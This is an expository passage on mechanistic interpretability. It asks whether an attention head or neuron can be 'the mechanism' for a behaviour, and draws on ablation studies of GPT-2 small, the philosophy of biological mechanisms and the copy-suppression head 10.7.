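# Whether a single attention head or neuron can be the mechanism for a behaviour

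## What is claimed when a head or neuron is called the mechanism

A localization claim attributes something a neural network does to one named component or a small set of components. The component is usually an attention head or a neuron, both small parts of the language models behind chatbots. Such claims are common in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal computations. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) lists cases including heads that continue a repeated phrase, heads that copy a name and heads that suppress copying.

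Researchers often test a localization claim by removing the component and running the network again. Sometimes the behaviour continues, because other parts of the network make up for the loss. The phrase "this head is the mechanism" can mean several things, and whether the result refutes the claim depends on which one was meant.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers.

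Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at any token position is therefore a running sum of the original token and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but a later layer can use whatever an earlier layer put there. Each layer has two halves, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If h₀ is the vector for the original token, and aₖ and mₖ are what the two halves of layer k add, then the stream after layer n is

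h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

The attention half consists of several attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which run in parallel and whose outputs are summed. A head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, which determines how much it draws from that position. A head "attends" to the positions with high weights. It multiplies the information it draws by a learned matrix, which determines what the head copies, and adds the result at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. For example, a head could copy names perfectly and still attend to the wrong name.

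The MLP half processes each position separately and consists of neurons, usually thousands per layer. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. The output of an MLP layer is therefore a sum over neurons, just as the output of an attention layer is a sum over heads. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a main reason why explanations in terms of single neurons are difficult.

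After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a rescaling step that researchers can hold constant. Each head and neuron at the last position adds a positive or negative share to each logit, so it makes sense to ask how much one head contributed.

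### The indirect-object task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs it. In such research, a behaviour is a specified pattern of outputs on a specified set of inputs, with a measure of success. Here the inputs are sentences from a few templates with varying names, places and objects, and the measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

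Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the late layers, which they called name mover heads, that attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name into the prediction. Removing all of these heads at once left the model's preference for "Mary" almost as strong as before, because other heads copied the name instead.

The heads that took over are called backup name mover heads. The name movers also depend on heads in earlier layers, some of which detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John), carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John". Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to. The whole circuit, the set of components and connections that together carry out the task, has 26 heads in seven classes.

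### Ablation, patching and direct effect

Suppose a name mover head adds 5 to the logit of "Mary" and 3 to the logit of "John", since it slightly raises the logits of all common first names. The rest of the network adds 11 to "Mary" and 10 to "John", so the totals are 16 and 13, and "Mary" leads by 3.

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the case at hand, then running the rest of the model. In zero ablation, the replacement is a vector of zeros. If no other component's output changes, "Mary" falls to 11, "John" falls to 10 and the lead shrinks to 1. But both drops include the 3 points that this head gives to any name, so a word that is not a name may now overtake them. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual output as a kind of constant.

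Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Wang and colleagues used sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. In the invented example, the average output gives 3 points to each name, so the totals become 14 and 13. The lead is 1 again, but names keep their general advantage over other words.

Resample ablation takes the replacement from the model's run on one other input, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". On that sentence the head might add 3.2 to "Mary" and 2.9 to "John", which leaves a lead of 1.3. A different sentence would give a slightly different figure, so researchers average over several. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the reference inputs and preserve what is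 constant across them. The choice of reference inputs therefore determines what the experiment removes.

Activation patching is the more general technique. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's output, and then runs the model on a second prompt, replacing the component's output with the saved one. The two prompts usually differ in a single respect. For example, the second prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". "Mary" now trails by 3 points, and the head accounts for 2 of them. Inserting the head's output from the original sentence changes its share from −2 to +2, so the total moves from −3 to +1 and the model wrongly answers "Mary".

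Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. Denoising inserts a component's output from the intact prompt into a run on the altered prompt, and tests whether that output is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising does the reverse, and tests whether the component's normal output is needed to maintain the behaviour. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing. Even a successful restoration needs careful interpretation, because a late head's saved output already contains the results of all the earlier computation that the head drew on.

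The direct effect of a component is what its output adds to the score of the answer without passing through later components. For the invented head it is 2 points, 5 for "Mary" minus 3 for "John". Researchers can read it straight off the sum. If o is the head's output at the last position, u_Mary and u_John are the stored vectors for the two names, and σ is the rescaling factor, then the direct effect on the lead, measured against an output of zero, is

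o · (u_Mary − u_John) / σ.

An ordinary ablation instead measures the total effect, because it lets later components respond to the change. If they respond to the loss of the head by adding 1.7 points in favour of "Mary", the lead falls only from 3 to 2.7, although the head's direct effect was 2. Researchers call this compensation "self-repair". *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two measures layer by layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that they disagreed in most layers. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. A head early in the network may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because everything it does passes through other components.

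### Five readings of the claim

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations, units and transformations that together produce a behaviour, which is close to what philosophers of science mean by the word. Such a mechanism normally has several parts, so researchers who call one head the mechanism are either making a very strong claim or using the word loosely, and their papers often don't make clear which. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. In one of their examples, a patching experiment shows only that changing some components changes the output, but the researchers describe it as the discovery of *the* mechanism.

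At least five different claims can stand behind the sentence "this head is the mechanism for that behaviour":

1. The head contributes to the behaviour.
2. The head fills a role in a larger mechanism.
3. The head does the work in the undisturbed network.
4. The behaviour cannot occur without the head.
5. The head is the whole mechanism.

The same five descriptions apply to a neuron. Some can be true of a component when others are false. In the indirect-object task, a name mover head in GPT-2 small fits the descriptions of contributing, filling a role and doing the work, but the model can still do the task without that head, and the head could not do the task alone.

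The claim that a head contributes to a behaviour is weak, because it requires only that the head's output raises the score of the right answer, directly or through other components. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model's performance generally has many contributors and no single decisive one. The claim also doesn't specify what the head does. If the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John", the head could be copying "Mary", lowering the score of "John", or raising both scores by unequal amounts.

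A head's role is what it does and what the rest of the system needs it for. A name mover's role is to copy the name it attends to into the output. The S-inhibition heads' role is to change where the name movers attend, so they affect the answer without writing it themselves. A role is harder to establish than a contribution. Quirke notes that damage after a head is removed shows that the head is worth studying but does not explain why it matters. A head's role can also differ between behaviours. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated phrases, but Wang and colleagues found that in this task their output signals that "John" has occurred before and where. Neurons can have roles too. In a toy example that Heimersheim and Nanda made up, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize".

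A head or neuron may be called the mechanism because it produces the behaviour when nobody intervenes on the network. On an ordinary run, the name movers do the copying and the backup heads mostly do not. A backup head may still have a role even if it did nothing on that run. A claim about the ordinary run does not predict what would happen after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues raise this difficulty in their conclusion, where they ask whether the output is due to the component that has the effect in the intact network or to those that compensate once it is gone.

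The claim that the behaviour cannot occur without the head does imply such a prediction, which fails for the name movers. The claim also needs a threshold, since most ablations weaken a behaviour and few abolish it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a milder version, defining a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially degrades a task while barely affecting unrelated tasks. The condition about unrelated tasks matters because a component can be indispensable to a task without being specific to it. In early tests, Wang and colleagues removed the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the model still identified indirect objects well except when the first layer was removed. This does not show that the first MLP layer is the mechanism for identifying indirect objects, since it may supply something that nearly every task requires.

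The strongest claim is that the head is the whole mechanism and produces the behaviour from the input by itself. Barez and colleagues describe a test of this claim for circuits, which replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt and checks whether the behaviour remains. A name mover head alone would probably fail, because without the earlier heads nothing would shift its attention from "John" to "Mary". Barez and colleagues make the same point about induction heads, which need a head in an earlier layer to help find the place to copy from.

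A component can be the whole mechanism for a behaviour and still be dispensable. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, where the output is correct if either succeeds. Each circuit could perform the entire task alone, so the model could lose either one without any change in its answers.

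## What philosophy of science requires of a mechanism and its parts

Philosophers of biology argued about dispensable parts long before anyone studied attention heads, because organisms have many duplicate parts. Their theories of functions and mechanisms let us say what a part does without claiming that nothing else could do it. This literature also shows why removing a part can be a poor test of whether it belongs to a mechanism.

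### Functions and the capacities of a larger system

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel analysed statements about functions as claims of necessity, so that "the function of chlorophyll is to enable plants to photosynthesise" means roughly that plants cannot photosynthesise without chlorophyll. Hearts are a counterexample, since artificial pumps can also keep an animal's blood circulating. A defender of Nagel could reply that a heart is necessary under normal circumstances. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, answered that the function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, but a person with a healthy right kidney can do without it. If only the pair had a function, then scientists who at first knew only of the left kidney would have been wrong in everything they said about its function, simply because people have a second one.

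Cummins's own definition starts from a capacity of the containing system, such as the circulatory system's capacity to transport oxygen. An analysis explains the capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts and showing how their organisation combines them. Let s be the system, ψ the capacity to be explained, x a part, and φ something that x can do. The function of x in s is to φ, relative to an analysis A, if:

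1. x is capable of φ-ing in s, and
2. A adequately explains the capacity of s to ψ, in part by appealing to the capacity of x to φ.

The heart pumps and makes sounds. Pumping is its function relative to the usual analysis of circulation, because that analysis explains circulation by the pumping and not by the sounds. The same part may have a different function, or none, relative to a different capacity. Cummins compares this to an assembly line that makes several products, where a worker's skill may matter to one product and be irrelevant to another.

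The definition does not require x to be the only part that can φ, or ψ to stop when x is removed. In the indirect-object task, a name mover head therefore has the function of copying "Mary", relative to Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small, even though backup heads exist. The head would lack this function if it could not copy names, or if an adequate explanation of the task made no use of its copying.

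Cummins also notes that something may be capable of pumping without ever functioning as a pump. Similarly, if researchers want to explain a model's ordinary performance, copying is not a function of a backup head that can copy names but does not do so on ordinary runs. The head's copying does have a function if they want to explain why the model can still complete the sentence after damage.

The definition is permissive, and Cummins tests it on a deliberately trivial case. Each part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and the noises add up to the noise of the whole, so he asks whether the heart has the function of making a throbbing sound. He answers that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity to be explained, the two differ in kind, and the parts are organised in a complex way. A list of how many points each head adds to the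 lead of "Mary" resembles the list of noises, since every entry is a smaller amount of what is to be explained. An account in which one head detects a repeated name and another redirects attention does better by Cummins's standard.

### Roles in a mechanism

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, argues that Cummins left the idea of organisation too vague. Craver restricts Cummins's analysis to mechanisms, which are entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing condition. A part's role is its place in that organisation, including what it acts on, where it is and when it acts.

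Craver illustrates what organisation adds by comparing the circulatory system with a glass of gin, a contrast he borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt. The volume of the gin is the sum of the volumes of its portions, however they are arranged, whereas a heart and a kidney cannot change places. The contributions to a transformer's logits also depend on one another, even though each logit is a sum, like the gin's volume. For example, backup heads copy more after the name movers are removed.

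Craver also distinguishes three ways of describing the same activity. An isolated description covers what a part does by itself, for example that the heart contracts. A contextual description adds what the activity contributes to the larger mechanism, for example that the heart circulates blood. A constitutive description gives the smaller mechanism inside the part, here the heart's muscle fibres. Someone can know that spark plugs produce sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine. Likewise, a researcher may know that a head copies the token it attends to without knowing what the copy contributes to any behaviour.

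Craver says that one often cannot add or remove parts of a mechanism at will without disturbing the whole. The "often" makes this a generalisation about mechanisms, so a part need not be irreplaceable to have a role in one.

### The mutual manipulability test

A theory of roles still needs a way to tell which parts belong to a given mechanism. In the book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability, in which changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate it with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which moves backwards when something touches its head. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain touch-sensitive neuron is involved. The test has these steps:

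1. Establish that the neuron is part of the worm.
2. Change the neuron's activity and see whether the worm's behaviour changes. For example, silence the neuron, tap the worm's head and check whether it still reverses. Or stimulate the neuron without a tap and check whether the worm reverses anyway.
3. Change the worm's behaviour and see whether the neuron's activity changes. For example, tap the head so that the worm reverses, and record whether the neuron fires.

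If the neuron passes every step, it is relevant to the behaviour. If neither the neuron nor the behaviour changes when the other is changed, the neuron is irrelevant. If the effect runs in only one direction, Craver and colleagues regard the question as open. In a language model, ablation and patching correspond to the second step, and recording a head's activity on a prompt that elicits the behaviour corresponds to the third.

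The second step is meant to exclude mere correlates. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote an example from Craver's book. Blood flow in the brain increases while a person performs a mental task, but preventing the increase does not stop the person from performing the task. Craver concludes that the increase is not part of the mechanism.

### The objection about parts and wholes

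Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the third step is impossible as Craver first described it. Craver took his notion of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. In that theory, an ideal intervention for testing whether one thing affects another must change the first and reach the second only through it. A drug that lowers fever and separately relieves pain therefore cannot be used to test whether lowering a fever relieves pain.

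The behaviour of a whole consists of what its parts do, so changing it means changing some of the parts in the same act. Baumgartner and Gebharter give the example of the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops and the tissue collapses. The movement of the ions is part of the folding, not an effect of it, so the touch is a "fat-handed" intervention, meaning one that changes both at once. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that the test, combined with Woodward's original theory, implies either that nothing is a component of a mechanism or that being a component is a form of causation.

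They propose using the fat-handedness as evidence. If every available way of changing the whole also changes some of its parts, the best explanation may be that the whole consists of those parts. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2016), go further and define the relation between a mechanism and its components by the impossibility of intervening on them separately.

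Craver and colleagues accept that nobody can affect a whole's parts by intervening on the whole, so they redescribe the experiment. They treat the behaviour as a process that starts with an input, the tap, and ends with an output, the backward movement. In the third step, the researcher intervenes on the tap, which is separate from the neuron's activity and comes before it, then measures both the neuron and the movement. Each experiment now tests an ordinary causal link. A component that passes these tests lies causally between the input and the output, an idea Harinen (2014) had developed earlier in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

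The revised test adds a matching condition, which requires the activity produced by intervening on the part to resemble its activity during the behaviour. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster but never kills it, so killing the neuron with extreme stimulation provides no evidence about its role in the worm's normal response. The same caution applies to a language model, because a researcher can set an attention head's output to values that no text would produce.

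Baumgartner and Casini reply that the new version turns constitution into ordinary causation. Tapping the worm changes the input to the behaviour, but in their view, changing the behaviour itself would require changing how inputs lead to outputs, for instance by rewiring the worm's brain. This objection is serious for a philosopher who wants a non-causal relation between wholes and parts. It matters less for a claim about an attention head, because researchers mostly want to know whether the head carries information from the prompt to the answer, which is a causal question.

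Baumgartner and Casini's other complaint, which matters more in practice, is that the revised test can show that a part belongs to a mechanism but cannot rule a part out.

### Redundancy and recovery

Craver and colleagues use Cummins's kidney example to explain why a failed test proves so little. Both kidneys normally help to regulate the concentration of the blood. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, and the measured concentration does not change unless the body is under unusual strain. Yet the removed kidney had been helping to regulate it. Passing the test is therefore sufficient but not necessary for being a component.

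This makes Craver's earlier argument about blood flow seem incomplete. The task can still be performed without the increase in blood flow, but the body can also still remove waste without one of its kidneys. Excluding blood flow from the mechanism therefore requires further evidence that it is not a redundant part, as a single kidney is. The same evidence is needed to exclude an attention head whose ablation changes nothing.

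Baumgartner and Gebharter state a weaker requirement, which they regard as uncontroversial: a part is not a component if it makes no difference to the behaviour under any circumstances. A kidney meets this requirement because it makes a difference when the other kidney is missing. A name mover head also meets it if removing the head affects the behaviour once the backup heads are disabled too. But a backup head meets it as well, so researchers cannot use the requirement to identify which head actually caused the output on an ordinary run. Philosophers discuss that question as a problem of preemption.

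Besides redundant parts, the revised test misses some necessary ones. Craver and colleagues mention the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the axle between the pedals. Nobody can ride without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by manipulating it, and it does not change when the rider starts to pedal. An attention head that adds almost the same vector on every prompt could be similar. Later layers might rely on that vector, even though a researcher could not use the head's activity to tell one prompt from another.

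A further problem is that the system can change after the damage and recover. *Neurobiology*, a chapter in a Cambridge Companion edited by David Hull and Michael Ruse, describes what happens when an animal loses the balance organ in one ear. At first its eyes are drawn towards the damaged side even when its head is still. Within two or three days the brain starts to compensate and this symptom disappears, although the organ does not grow back. A researcher who examined the animal a week later could wrongly conclude that the organ had nothing to do with keeping the eyes steady.

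Psychologists who study patients with brain damage have traditionally assumed that damage removes part of the cognitive system and leaves the rest organised as before. Fischer-Baum and Campana, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, call this the transparency or subtractivity assumption. They defend the field's logic against the objection that brains are highly plastic, arguing that physical change in a brain does not clearly imply a reorganised cognitive system.

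In a language model, this assumption is partly true by design. Ablating a head leaves all the other weights unchanged, and the model does not learn anything before its next answer. Any compensation must therefore come from connections formed during training.

### Direct and complex localization

Biologists often study a mechanism in two stages, which *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) summarises for readers in AI. Decomposition divides a phenomenon into subfunctions, and localization assigns each subfunction to a part of the system. *Discovering Complexity* (William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, 1993), a standard work on this strategy, distinguishes direct localization, in which one part performs the whole task, from complex localization, in which different parts perform different subtasks and the behaviour depends on how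 they work together.

Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, practised direct localization in the early nineteenth century by assigning whole mental faculties to separate regions of the brain. A direct localization of the indirect-object task in one name mover head would have to attribute every step to that head, from detecting that "John" occurs twice to outputting "Mary". The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe is a complex localization, because different classes of heads do different jobs.

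For a single head, direct localization means that the head is the whole mechanism, while complex localization means that it has a role in a larger mechanism. Neither claim implies that the head is irreplaceable.

### Rival accounts of how parts and functions correspond

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that functions and parts correspond one to one. Their accounts differ in whether they compare several systems or examine one, and in whether any single part can perform the function.

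Multiple realization is the thesis that systems with different parts can have the same function or state. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain is unlikely to be a single kind of brain state, since an octopus and a human could both be in pain despite very different nervous systems. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences other than physics. Economists can state laws about money, for example, although coins, notes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common. If this is right, knowing which part performs a function in one system does not show what kind of part performs it in another.

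Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor assumed. They count two systems as a case of it only if the systems do the same thing in relevantly different ways. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design do not qualify, because the metal does not affect how they pull out a cork. By this standard, two language models that complete the same sentence with differently numbered heads qualify only if the heads also work in relevantly different ways.

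When the name movers in GPT-2 small are ablated and backup heads replace them, a single set of weights supports the behaviour before and after the ablation. This shows that a role can pass from one head to another within that model, but not that a separately trained model uses different heads or a different method. Conversely, two models might use quite different methods while neither has any backup. Since the backup heads also copy the name, Polger and Shapiro would have reason to see the takeover as the same method carried out by another part.

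In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined degeneracy in biology as the ability of structurally different elements within one system to perform the same function or yield the same output. They contrasted it with redundancy, in which the elements are identical. The genetic code is an example, since different triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid. Unlike identical elements, degenerate elements may perform the same function in some conditions and different functions in others.

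Cathy Price and Karl Friston applied the idea to brain damage in 2002. If either of two brain systems is enough for a task, a patient who loses one can still perform it, so a study of patients with one lesion each may find no region that the task requires. They recommended combining lesion studies with brain imaging, which can show which regions a recovered patient uses. The equivalent for a language model is to ablate one head and measure the other heads' outputs as well as the final answer.

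Distributed representation is a more radical alternative, because no single part performs the function. The psychologist Karl Lashley anticipated it in his studies of memory and brain injury. He held that intact parts of the brain could take over memory functions lost through injury elsewhere, which he called equipotentiality (W. W. Norton, *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*). He also proposed a law of mass action, under which performance of a complex function declines in proportion to the extent of the injury.

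Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the idea precise for artificial networks in 1986. In their scheme, a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and each unit helps represent many items. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that the concepts people use to describe a task may correspond only to such patterns, while the individual units have no meaning in those terms. Seet and colleagues see the same obstacle in current networks, which tend to represent more features than they have neurons, and conclude that attempts to assign a concept to one neuron will typically fail. A distributed function differs from one with a backup because it never had a single component whose work another could take over.

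The accounts lead to different expectations about what researchers should find:

| Account | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Direct localization | One component produces the whole behaviour when the other components carry no information about the input. |
| Complex localization | Changes to different components disrupt different subtasks, such as choosing a name and copying it. |
| Redundancy | Several components do the same thing in the same way, and the function fails only when all of them are gone. |
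| Degeneracy | Components that work differently can each support the function, and they may differ in what else they do. |
| Distributed representation | The joint activity of many components carries the information or performs the function, and no component does so alone. |
| Multiple realization across systems | Separate systems show the same behaviour, and their parts produce it in relevantly different ways. |
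| Takeover within one system | A component contributes little in the intact system and more after another component is gone. |

Some observations fit several rows. Lashley's law describes a gradual decline as more components are lost. This would be expected of a distributed function, but it could also occur if many similar components each did a share of the work. To tell these apart, a researcher has to find out what one component can do, as well as what happens when it is missing.

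### Application to neural networks

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply the theory of mechanisms to neural networks. They point out that neurons and attention heads are obvious structural units of a network but often don't match meaningful roles. Researchers should therefore not assume that the parts named in a network's design are the parts needed to explain its behaviour. A useful part might be a pattern across many neurons or a group of heads.

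Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and have its own mechanism, involving ion channels, and neither level is more mechanistic than the other. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. They see a similar pluralism in causal abstraction, a formal theory of how simple causal models relate to detailed ones.

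Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that redescribes a network's activity using a larger set of candidate features. Depending on the researcher's settings, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Researchers often treat this as a failure to find the real features, but on a pluralist view both the coarse and fine descriptions may be useful.

Williams and colleagues also want researchers to study behaviour in unusual cases and the patterns in how it breaks down, because different internal methods can produce the same answers on easy inputs but different mistakes on hard ones. If two hypotheses about a head predict the same answer on every standard sentence, researchers may be able to tell them apart with a less standard one.

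In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold instead that a model's behaviour on a given range of inputs has a single ideal explanation, which consists of the model's internal computations over the representations it has learned. A proposed explanation that matches the model's outputs is faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activity at each layer.

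Backup heads are a good test of this requirement. An explanation of the indirect-object task that mentions only the backup heads could match the intact model's answers and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. A pluralist can agree with this, because researchers may choose whether to describe the network in terms of heads, neurons or larger patterns, but once they have chosen heads, their purposes do not affect which heads copied the name on a particular run.

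## Evidence from reading one component's weights and activity

Researchers can learn a lot about a head without removing it, by recording where it attends on real text and what it adds to the logits there, or by analysing its weights. The weights are the same for every input, so they also show how the head would treat words absent from the recorded text. This evidence bears mainly on the claim that a head fills a role.

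### A head that suppresses copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most complete studies of a single head. It examines head 10.7 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover because it lowers the score of "Mary", the correct answer, in the indirect-object task. That task alone does little to explain why a model would have such a head. McDougall and colleagues found that the head also suppresses copying on ordinary text, where it improves the model's predictions on average.

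For example, "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". The head contributes to this in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", which already occurs in the phrase.
2. At the position of "and", the head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" as the most likely word.

When the researchers ablate the head, the model predicts "love" again.

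In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary". Because "Mary" also occurs earlier in the sentence, head 10.7 lowers the name's score, but not enough to change the answer. McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's input from the name movers with activity from unrelated sentences, and the head then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John". The head therefore counteracts the name movers, and does so less when they are weaker, which is one source of self-repair.

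To see how common copy suppression is, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if the same earlier word was among the model's ten most confident predictions before the head acted, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words whose logits it lowered most. They read the model's early predictions with the "logit lens", which compares the residual stream partway through the network with the stored vector for each token. Of the sampled predictions, 80% met all three conditions.

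### Tests on the weights

A head has two combined weight matrices. W_QK determines where it attends, and W_OV determines what it writes. Let eₜ be the vector that represents token t after the first MLP layer, and uₛ the stored vector with which the model scores token s at the output. If the head attends only to t, it changes the logit of s by

uₛ · W_OV eₜ,

apart from rescaling. Copy suppression implies that this number should be very negative when s and t are the same token. McDougall and colleagues calculated it for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head would suppress most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

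Now suppose that the stream at the current position contains only a prediction of s. The head's attention score for an earlier token t is then

uₛ · W_QK eₜ,

and it should be highest when t is the predicted token. This was true for 95.7% of tokens. There is a less interesting explanation, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output. A head that merely looked for earlier copies of the current token might therefore pass the test. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing uₛ with eₛ, which represents a token the model has just read. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

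These calculations use simplified inputs, since a real residual stream contains much more than one prediction. The result for W_OV largely holds on real text. In 78% of cases where the head gave an earlier token at least 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The most suppressed token was often closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

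### The share of the head's effect explained

A head could suppress copying and also do many other things. To find out how much of its effect copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else that the head does. Its output at each position is a sum of contributions from the earlier tokens it attends to, so they could edit these one by one:

1. They kept the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the others with their averages.
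2. From each contribution they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the score of the token it came from.

If the model's predictions barely change, the retained part accounts for most of what the head does. The researchers measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model originally gives token i the probability pᵢ and the edited model gives it qᵢ, the divergence is

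D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

which is zero when the predictions are identical. The share explained is 1 − D_kept / D_ablated. Here D_kept is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_ablated is the average divergence after mean ablation of the head's direct effect.

Suppose only two words are possible, and the intact model gives "war" 80% and "love" 20%. Ablation changes this to 40% and 60%, a divergence of 0.335. With only copy suppression retained, the figures are 70% and 30%, a divergence of 0.026. The share explained is 1 − 0.026/0.335, or about 92%.

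The share was 76.9% over OpenWebText and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. These figures do not measure how much of the head's output is copy suppression, because KL divergence gives small errors little weight. In the invented case, the retained part undoes only three quarters of the shift in probability but scores 92%. The score also depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with the model's loss, which depends on the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next. Copy suppression explained 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when they counted the size of each change regardless of whether it helped or harmed. The procedure also left more than half of the effect intact for many other heads in the last three layers, so a score of 50% would not have been impressive.

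A stricter test gave a less favourable result. The procedure above keeps the tokens the model is predicting, but it doesn't show that the head attends to them because they are predicted. McDougall and colleagues therefore recalculated the head's attention using only the part of the stream that points along the predicted token's output vector, which recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting a correction for each token raised the figure to 61%. In a post about the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that they had long been convinced these output vectors were the head's main input, and that only this experiment showed them they were wrong.

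The head's output is therefore well established. The head also clearly attends mostly to words the model is already predicting, but some of the signal that directs its attention there remains unexplained. The result may not carry over fully to larger models. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium, but none as clean as 10.7.

### Labels from narrow tests

Earlier work had labelled head 10.7 a negative name mover in the indirect-object task and an "anti-induction" head on repeated random sequences. An anti-induction head lowers the score of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Copy suppression explains both behaviours. Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies*, reached a similar conclusion about heads that seemed to favour learned facts over false statements in the prompt. These heads suppress copying in general, so strengthening them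 can suppress a correct fact too. Their behaviour also varied with the subject matter, especially in larger models.

Induction heads show how a label can shift in meaning. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism in a two-layer model that predicts "Smith":

1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Smith" now carries the information that "Mary" came before it.
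2. At the second "Mary", a head in the second layer looks for a position with that information and finds "Smith".
3. The second head raises the logit of "Smith".

Catherine Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by their behaviour. They gave models a sequence of random tokens twice. During the repeat, they scored each head on how much it attended to the token that came next the first time and how much it raised that token's logit. A head can score highly on both without using the two-head mechanism.

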